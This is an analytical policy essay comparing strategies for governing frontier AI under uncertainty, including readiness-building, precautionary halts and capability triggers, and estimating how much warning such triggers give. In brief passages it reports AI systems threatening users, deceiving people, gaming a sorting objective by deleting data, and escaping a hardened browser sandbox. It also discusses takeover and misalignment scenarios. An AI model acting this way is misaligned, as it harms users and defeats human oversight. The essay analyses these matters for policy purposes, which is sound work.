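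Real programmes may be much cheaper than the 2 units assumed in the example. Suppose one unit is $10 billion, so restriction means forgoing $300 billion and the catastrophe costs $10 trillion. A $200 million testing programme then breaks even if it adds only 0.04 points to *q*, or 0.8 points if it has a 1 in 20 chance of working. So Winter and Bullock are probably right that cheap measures are worth trying. To repay its cost a thousand times over, however, the programme would have to add 41 points to *q*, or the catastrophe would have to be far larger.

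The bar is so low that almost any cheap measure passes if it helps at all, so the argument doesn't show which measures to fund first or rule out that some could do harm. Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that regulators with new powers may use them too soon. In the example, each extra percentage point of false alarms causes a loss of 0.285. If a stronger agency restricted safe models 17% of the time instead of 10%, that would cancel the benefit of adding 4 points to *q*. Winter and Bullock reply that gathering information, testing models and hiring staff are not easily misused powers, and that elected bodies should supervise the agencies. Better tests could also reduce false alarms. Cutting them from 10% to 3% would offset the whole readiness budget without any change in *q*.

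Winter and Bullock do not estimate the gain from any of their measures. The table lists how each might raise *q* and what evidence could show that it had.

| Measure | How it could raise *q* | What could show a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, transparency and audits | Officials hear of a danger earlier | Reports that arrive in time to change a decision |
| Whistleblower protection | Officials learn what a company conceals | Useful disclosures, known only afterwards |
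| Information sharing | Agencies lose less time passing on warnings | Timed emergency exercises |
| Government evaluations | Testers catch what a developer missed | Trials on models with deliberately hidden abilities |
| Security for weights | Holding back a model still works | Simulated break-ins |
| Hiring and a reserve corps | Officials decide and act faster | Exercises with and without the extra staff |
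| Definitions an agency can update | Existing rules reach new kinds of model | Months saved over amending a law |
| No broad pre-emption | States can act when Congress does not | State laws that prove useful, known only afterwards |

Governments could test evaluations, the security of model weights, and staffing now at modest cost. The benefits of whistleblower protection are much harder to show in advance because they depend on rare cases of concealment. The gain from leaving state laws in place is also uncertain. Winter and Bullock themselves say that states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports, so state laws would mostly keep some information reaching the public until Congress acts.

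Even good exercises would not give a separate figure for each measure, because each measure's effect depends on the others. With all three links in the worked example at 80%, a measure that only makes a timely warning more likely must raise the chance of one by 6.4 percentage points to add 4.1 points to *q*. If officials would act on a warning only 40% of the time, the measure must raise the chance of a timely warning by 12.9 points for the same gain. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reaches a similar view in designing an international index, treating readiness as a "composite capacity problem" that no single law or programme can solve.

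The programme's greatest weakness is that most of its proposals would help officials recognise a danger and choose a response without giving them the power to carry it out. An agency with excellent staff may learn that a model is dangerous but have no legal power to stop its release. Winter and Bullock call for flexible legal authorities in general terms, but they leave out wider emergency powers because governments might abuse them.

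### Convenience, timing and attention

AI companies would find much of this programme easy to accept. Winter and Bullock report that none of the companies covered by the federal reporting rule objected to its basic idea, and that some leading companies have asked for audits. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, recommends the strategy in his newsletter *Import AI 456* as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating. The Future of Life Institute lists "industry convenience concerns" among the topics of its podcast interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*.

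Bullock accepts that companies may benefit, since they might prefer a government that can regulate competently and in a targeted way if public demand for regulation surges. He tells people who want strict rules now that his approach is still better than the status quo. In the essay, he and Winter advise them to support these measures while still campaigning for stronger ones. They also oppose leaving safety to the industry, because for-profit companies put their shareholders first and a voluntary standard cannot bind a company that decides to ignore it.

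Corporate support does not make a policy wrong, but the programme's regulatory restraint is much easier to get than its government capacity. A government can avoid heavy regulation by doing nothing, whereas building capacity requires money and usually new laws. Because the programme does not make restraint conditional on building capacity, a company can endorse both and still enjoy years of restraint without the capacity. Winter and Bullock describe something like this with evaluations. Almost nobody opposes them in public, yet people in Washington have treated a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to create a federal testing regime as a gesture with no serious chance of passing.

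A reader who commented on Bullock's article liked separating the work of building capacity from the decision about when to use it, but thought the decision would be the harder problem. Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate when it "becomes clear" that they must, to deal with some intolerable risk. They do not say how clear it has to be, and Bullock admits he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when that point has come. Waiting for clarity is also in tension with their own point about exponential trends. If officials are slow to recognise such trends, they may also be slow to recognise when to act, however well staffed they are.

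Winter and Bullock's willingness to spend almost unlimited political capital is hard to reconcile with a Congress that passed 27 laws in a year. A statutory basis for CAISI, whistleblower protections, a federal reporting duty and new hiring powers would compete for time with one another and with all other legislation. They would also compete with restrictions on AI, so campaigners who want both would have less of Congress's time for each. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are more politically realistic than a moratorium on data centres or a treaty against frontier AI, neither of which they think has a chance of becoming law soon. The state laws already passed support their argument on transparency, but there is much less evidence that a federal testing regime could pass. Political attention to AI may also rise suddenly, as Ball thinks it did in Washington after Mythos. Legislators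 who had already drafted a capacity bill could then advance it before others used the opportunity to push for stricter rules.

### Fixing the response or leaving it open

If-then commitments and capacity-building protect against different mistakes. An if-then commitment settles the response before a crisis, but only for dangers foreseen when it was written. Capable officials can respond to unforeseen dangers, but they have to decide what to do under pressure, while companies lobby them and the evidence is still in dispute.

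Which matters more depends on how predictable the danger is. Suppose that in the worked example the chances of a timely warning and of an effective response are both 80%. Officials with a trigger act on 80% of the dangers it covers and none of the others, while officials relying on judgement act on half of all dangers. Ignoring any difference in false alarms, the trigger is better if it covers more than 62.5% of the likely dangers. At that share, either approach alone gives a *q* of 0.32, while using triggers for the foreseen dangers and judgement for the rest gives 0.44. The improvement is worth 5.8, nearly three times the readiness budget.

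Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, though they give them only a sentence. A legislature could also set when officials must decide without prescribing what they decide. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*, the economist Sam Hammond interpreted a dispute between the American government and Anthropic over the company's Fable model in roughly these terms, as the first use of a 30-day review period under an executive order on cybersecurity. He also said that CAISI had been barred from meetings and from publishing research. If he was right on both points, the government had a deadline for its decision but had sidelined the people best qualified to advise on it.

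## The rival views: restrict now, or wait without commitments

Learning before acting makes sense only if society can safely wait and preparing is worth the effort. Supporters of a halt to AI development think waiting is too dangerous. Some opponents of AI bills think existing law and ordinary government are enough. Other critics object to the demand for evidence, arguing that companies control much of it or that AI has already done enough harm to justify new rules.

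### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) makes the legal case for acting early. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, imagines a regulator whose scientists warn that a new technology could do enormous harm but cannot say how likely this is. He thinks only a radical libertarian would want the regulator to wait for a precise figure. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise figures, although he grants that AI is more uncertain than either.

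His rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the opening section's example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 for never acting, 1,002 for learning first, and 30 for restricting at once. The loss from learning first is the largest because society invests in readiness and then the response fails. The loss from restricting at once is small because the example assumes that an early restriction always works. Maximin therefore favours restriction, and would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a million, because it ignores probability.

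Tokson avoids that result by applying the rule only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial, so someone still has to estimate the risk roughly. Some critics of AI regulation say this is impossible because nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. Tokson replies that the parts of such a catastrophe have precedents. In a typical extinction scenario, researchers build AI more capable than people, its goals diverge from theirs, and humanity dies out after losing its dominance. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete the data because that was quickest. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. An expert can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

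The answer will be very rough. Suppose the three guesses are 50%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 5%. If each could be off by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40%. In the worked example, with *q* at 0.9, learning first is only slightly better than doing nothing at the bottom of that range, and restricting now is clearly the best policy at the top. So Tokson's method may show that the risk isn't trivial, which is all he needs, but it can't identify the policy with the lowest expected cost.

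Winter and Bullock accept the logic of guarding against a catastrophic loss but doubt that it favours restriction. If democracies restrict AI, authoritarian states will almost certainly keep developing it, so the long-run danger may not fall. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. In either case, the worst outcome under restriction is also a catastrophe. In the worked example, a restriction that can fail has a worst-case loss of 1,030, the forgone benefits plus the catastrophic loss, so strict maximin would recommend doing nothing. Tokson himself asks only that regulation reduce the risk. This is more sensible than strict maximin, but it brings back the question of how much to give up for a given reduction in risk.

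He wanted only modest measures immediately. He supported California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, as a small step in the right direction. He rejects a "wait-and-see approach" in principle, but such requirements are compatible with learning first.

### A halt before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to go much further. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who see smoke often stay in their seats because nobody else is moving, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it acceptable to leave. He expected no such alarm before human-level AI arrived.

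Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give reasons to doubt that testing could fill the gap. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An automated process produces a model's behaviour, so nobody can say with confidence how the model will act in situations unlike its training. The hardest problems of alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals people intend, will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If AI takes over AI research, the remaining progress to superintelligence might take months or a few years. Reassuring results from today's tests are therefore weak evidence that those later systems will be safe, and tests may reveal a danger too late for anyone to prevent it.

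MIRI would have the United States and China lead a worldwide ban that might last for decades. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 was the first model to exceed ten times that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility. As a last resort, states could attack a facility that was building superintelligence.

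Scher and colleagues admit that this would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and opening some paths to authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Tokson says that a majority of experts put the risk that high, while Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% did. The computer scientist David Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, as Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*.

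A 10% risk alone does not favour a halt over learning first. The table uses the costs from the worked example to show how reliable a learn-then-act policy must be to beat an immediate restriction that always works.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | *q* needed | Chance needed at each link |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.77 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.98 | 99% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% can still prefer to learn first if the warning, the commitment and the response are all very reliable. Someone as worried as Krueger would need them to be nearly perfect. But a halt can also fail. If it has an 80% chance of working, its expected loss at a 10% risk rises from 30 to 50, and learning first requires a *q* of only 0.56. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal with China that was not enforced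 in other countries would probably gain a couple of years.

An agreed trigger partly answers Yudkowsky because it is meant to supply the missing alarm. People decide beforehand which result means that everyone must act. This won't help if no test can detect the danger, and the two sides disagree about whether one can. Winter and Bullock add that governments have a poor record of regulating technology they do not yet understand. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The country's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better.

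Supporters of a halt also make an option-value argument. Scher and colleagues warn that as chips spread and training methods improve, governments may lose the ability to verify any agreement. If the option to halt can expire, anyone who wants to keep it must invest in it now. MIRI proposes starting in much this way. The United States and China would begin tracking chips at home, share limited information, fund research on verification and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. All but the last of these steps are readiness investments. Later the two countries would notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

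MIRI also expects that a crisis or near miss might finally move governments to act. So its political plan may depend on a warning, though its case for a halt is that nobody can count on one. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a less restrictive plan from Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In it, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment.

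### Who produces the evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that sets this standard of evidence too high may never meet it, because companies have little reason to produce the evidence until a rule requires it.

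Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent. Lawyers advise them to be careful about putting risks in writing, because an engineer's email about a risk can later help the other side in court. Unless the law makes every developer keep such records, a developer that chooses to keep them creates evidence against itself that less careful developers avoid.

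Some harms are also harder to study. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudice remains in the associations it makes. Dangers without precedent leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only failure rates above about 28% (at 95% confidence, if the risk is the same on each flight).

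The companies that regulation would affect also fund and carry out much of the research. Most computer science professors have worked for large technology companies or taken their money. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was too uncertain, and Casper and colleagues see the same danger in AI. They point to a 2024 article by seventeen academics who wanted a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Five of the seventeen had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. It later carried a note that some affiliations were missing, without naming them. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article with care, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

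Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing information.

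They list fifteen process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports on computing power and on incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, a public institute for AI safety. The count predates the American state transparency laws.

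Most of this is hard to distinguish from the readiness programme in the previous section. Krueger, who thinks extinction is likely, co-wrote the paper, so that view is compatible with asking governments to start with paperwork. The disagreement with learn-then-act policy is mainly about triggers. A developer that designs a dangerous-capability test, runs it and interprets the result has more control over the evidence than tobacco companies had, because outside doctors could study smokers.

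Defenders of triggers can fairly reply that a trigger fixes the standard of proof before the result arrives. A company that has already said which result would be enough will find it awkward to then call for more research. This works only if outsiders can check the test and the trigger is worded precisely, and the wording in company frameworks is often imprecise. Casper and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason to let government or independent testers run the tests that matter most.

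### Harms already on record

Many AI ethics researchers think governments already have all the evidence they need to act, but on different harms. Gans starts from the open letter calling for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised that letter for dwelling on hypothetical risks in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They were concerned with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a huge scale and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media.

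People who want restrictions now would say that any reasonable trigger has already been met, and face recognition shows why. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to an image of the thief. If a rule had required police to stop using such software once tests showed large racial differences in its errors, it could have taken effect before his arrest.

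People dispute the evidence even for AI discrimination. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of it. They also warn that researchers tend to notice the harms closest to them. For example, Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, but in India caste, religion and language matter too. A policy of acting only on documented harm will therefore neglect people whom few researchers study.

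If-then commitments exclude these harms by design. Wrongful arrests, even well-documented ones, will not reach Karnofsky's threshold of $10 billion in damage. The critics see this exclusion as a choice about whose injuries count. Gebru also objects to what donors fund. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, a 2022 article for *Wired*, she argued that wealthy donors who worry about speculative catastrophes were shaping AI research.

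Some evidence suggests that talk of catastrophe does not distract the public from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. However, the experiments measured concern, so they do not test Gebru's complaint, which is about budgets and research agendas.

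The learn-then-act side can best reply that its argument for delay doesn't apply to these cases. A government gains little by waiting when a harm is already well understood, and it can regulate police software this year while it waits for evidence about weapons. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower laws can help with both, but not equally, because a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen does nothing for someone in Williams's position. The critics' point about competition is also strongest against Winter and Bullock, who would spend almost unlimited political capital on readiness.

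### Waiting, with the laws that already exist

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sees uncertainty as a reason to wait. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies real options analysis to regulators, who can act now or keep their authority in reserve. Rinehart argues that when the law falls further behind technology, the best response is often to wait for problems to emerge before acting.

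He does not think this leaves AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He warns against passing poor state laws just because companies want legal certainty. He thinks any regulation of speculative risks should come from the federal government. For existential risks, he says "detection is more important than prevention".

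That last remark is a large concession, because a government that waits needs someone to find out what AI can do and some way to act on the answer. Dixit and Pindyck's firm, by contrast, learns next year's price without any effort. Rinehart does not say who would do the detecting, or what would follow if they found something. His argument works better against hasty state bills than against all new legislation. Existing law mostly helps after somebody has suffered harm or broken a rule, so for the gravest risks his argument supports testing and reporting more than it supports passing nothing.

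Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, starts from a principle he calls permissionless innovation. It holds that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should step in only when someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. According to Winter and Bullock, he would have government respond to AI by enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. The R Street Institute (2023) gives a large role in this to professional bodies and other non-governmental groups, which set ethical norms, point out the risks of algorithms and help coordinate a global response.

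Nuclear power is the best historical example for this view. Winter and Bullock accept that heavy regulation made it too expensive in many places, and that cheap nuclear energy would probably have saved hundreds of thousands of people from dying of air pollution. But nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. Winter and Bullock think support for a hands-off policy usually rests on an unstated belief that AI will never be as powerful as those weapons.

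### Resilience instead of triggers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, openly defend that belief. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. They expect warnings along the way. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, they argue, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put such a system in charge of something important. They admit that leading models already deceive people to some degree, but regard this as an engineering problem that AI can help to detect.

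Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They think research on AI may settle this, as further observation did for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The comparison also supports investing in readiness, since astronomers could settle the question only because they already had telescopes.

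Until then, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that will help whichever view of AI is right. They reject calculations based on the probability of catastrophe, like those in the worked example, because there is no record of similar events from which to estimate that probability. They also believe a liberal state should not restrict people based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate many existing laws.

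The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) proposes resilience as the alternative, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. It gives the example of automated tools that search software for flaws. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and software became safer. For biological weapons, the paper proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

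They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so they think restricting releases would delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly, and governments would need increasingly harsh controls to delay it longer. They judge whether an intervention is "extraordinary" by whether it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. A law that blocked a model's release after a capability test would act on predicted harm and burden people not directly responsible, but it would not bypass democratic procedure if a legislature had passed it in the usual way. By these criteria, a trigger set in law is easier to justify than an emergency order.

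These opponents of early restriction accept quite different amounts of preparation.

| Position | What it accepts | What it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Real options | Enforcement of existing law; detection of existential risks; federal action on speculative risks | Hasty new AI laws, above all from states |
| Permissionless innovation | Enforcement of existing law; voluntary standards; warnings from professional bodies | Rules that make developers seek permission first |
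| Normal technology | Transparency duties, audits, incident reports, early warning systems, whistleblower and researcher protection, government expertise, research funding | Licensing, bans on open models, emergency orders that block releases |

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept most of Winter and Bullock's programme. They are also fairly favourable to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest step on which reasonable people can disagree. They do not oppose laws against present harms either. They think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, mass surveillance and inequality matter far more than catastrophe. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on misinformation or deepfakes.

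The most direct reply is that a few months' delay can matter a lot. A hospital can install a software patch in that time if somebody warns it, so a trigger that delays release can make resilience work better. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this when they say that restricting access might help in the short run. Resilience also takes money and coordination, and they concede that the American government has been poor at providing either. Resilience is an even weaker answer if society cannot recover from the first shock.

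Narayanan and Kapoor also ask policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, and they have begun to work out with their opponents what would count as a sign of that. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and Kokotajlo's team agree that AI would no longer be a normal technology if systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply, arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

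Both teams expected AI to match human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this would show that AI can do the corresponding jobs, so benchmark scores would not persuade them. The two teams are working on measures that would show early whose predictions are more accurate. If they succeed, governments would have a trigger that sceptics had helped to write.

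### The disputed facts

Much of the disagreement is about whether a clear warning will arrive in time to act on it. MIRI thinks nobody can rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unsafe systems to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts them with major ones. Learn-then-act policy works only if a test or a small incident reveals the danger early enough. The ethics critics think the warnings about present harms have already come.

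People also disagree about whether those who promise to act will do so. Casper and colleagues distrust companies that control the evidence against them. Supporters of a halt want American and Chinese inspectors present at large training runs because neither country would trust the other's word. Rinehart assumes that once a government understands a problem, it will deal with it. Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in Congress, which has yet to pass even the measures that both sides support.

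The dispute over tools is partly a technical one about whether controls would work. Scher and colleagues believe states could hold back superintelligence by limiting chips and research, but that each year of delay will make this harder. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls erode too fast to be worth much. If they are right, a halt is a poor option both now and later. If Scher and colleagues are right, a government that waits without tracking chips may be unable to impose a halt later.

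Finally, they disagree about how governments would use new powers. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would permanently expand their control over what people may build and publish, and cite the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as an early sign. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian control because they think the present course carries more. Winter and Bullock would first build the capacity to test and understand AI, without expanding emergency powers.

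## Does the warning come early enough?

A trigger helps only if it gives more warning time than the response takes, and that warning time depends on how fast the ability grows.

Suppose an ability doubles at a steady pace. The number of doublings between the trigger and the danger is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two levels, so

warning time = doubling time × log₂(danger level / trigger level).

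The formula requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. If danger starts at 40-hour tasks and a developer sets the trigger at 10 hours, the buffer is fourfold, so the time horizon has to double twice to reach the danger level. METR's results for 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of about seven months, which makes the warning about 14 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about eight months of warning. That estimate is based only on METR's results since late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which leaves just under six months.

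These figures are all best cases, because a trigger fires only when somebody runs the test. If a developer tests every three months, an ability can pass the trigger the day after a test, and eight months of warning become five. Outside testers may start even later. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may delay measurements or make it skip some releases. Developers also keep models private for a while. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October. A government that relies on tests of public models would not have known about them.

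### Why growth may not be smooth

The formula assumes steady doubling, but developers improve models in jumps. AISI runs two simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a long attack. No model had completed the Cooling Tower range until AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. That version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, although Anthropic had not announced a new model. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can change its estimate of what frontier AI can do, so a developer that tests only before each launch can miss a jump.

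The pace can also change. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the ability behind a trigger began improving faster by the same factor, a buffer meant to give eight months would give about four, or between three and five across the interval. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself.

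Some people think the usual trends exaggerate the danger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that AI is improving much more slowly at real work. Using OpenAI's data about its own researchers, he finds that the length of task AI can complete at an 80% success rate grew far less from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's figures show faster growth at lower success rates. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success was 23% on tasks of two to four hours in March, and 35% on tasks twice as long by October. The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in about seven months.

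The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A company that wants to replace an engineer needs work it can trust, so Naam's 80% is a fair test of economic change. But a criminal who can easily try an attack a hundred times may be content with 20%, so the slower trend is not very reassuring about misuse.

### Two thresholds in seven months, one law in twenty-six

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first Critical model on 1 September, 208 days later. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. The real interval may have been shorter,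 because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution and GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached that level.

Legislatures work on a different timescale. The Council of the European Union gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models over 26 months later, on 2 August 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California was much quicker with SB 53, its transparency law for frontier developers, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect three months later.

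Turning the formula round gives the buffer that each of these delays would require.

| Time from adoption or signature to effect | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (California) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months (New York) | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 26 months (European Union) | 13-fold | 90-fold | 475-fold |

A 90-fold buffer is too large to use in a policy. If danger starts at 40 hours on METR's scale, the trigger would be below half an hour, which models passed long ago. The table also leaves out the time it takes to draft and pass a law, which added three years in Europe. But legislators choose the delays in the table partly to give companies time to comply, and could choose shorter ones. California could move quickly because its law mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

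A government that already has the power to act may need only weeks, but even that can be too slow. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release 27 days later, on 3 September, after the company had strengthened its safeguards. A 30-day government review that began on 7 August would not have finished by then.

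### The grey zone

Everything so far assumes that people can tell when a model has reached the trigger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third tier of safeguards in its policy (ASL-3). These include stronger protection for the model's weights, as well as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was unable to help a novice make such a weapon. It had not established that the model had this ability.

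Hong and colleagues (2026) soon tested the question in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic material. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference of one person. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and from the pooled results the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

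Karnofsky had suggested that a trigger might mean a 10% chance of success. In the trial, four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, which is compatible with a rate as high as 15%, so the trial could not rule out a 10% rate even for them. Finishing these tasks is also only part of making a weapon. Much larger trials would narrow these ranges, but they would take longer, and this one already appeared about six months after the experiment ended, when newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

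In February 2026, Karnofsky, who was by then working on Anthropic's policy, concluded that he and others had been wrong to imagine a single line that a model would cross. There is instead a grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low, but nobody can yet show that it is high. He wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic had adopted ASL-3, there was still no compelling evidence of high risk. He expects AI companies to spend a long time in this zone, and he thinks a developer that slowed down alone while in it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

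The zone was much shorter for cybersecurity. It took OpenAI 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical to saying that it was. This is probably because people can let a model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether the attack works, whereas nobody can run an equally direct test for biological weapons. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but this proved little because the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI then tested it on 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra found and exploited two others that nobody had known about. In a separate test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

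Automated AI research lies somewhere in between. Under Anthropic's current policy, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval wide enough that the threshold may or may not have been met. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

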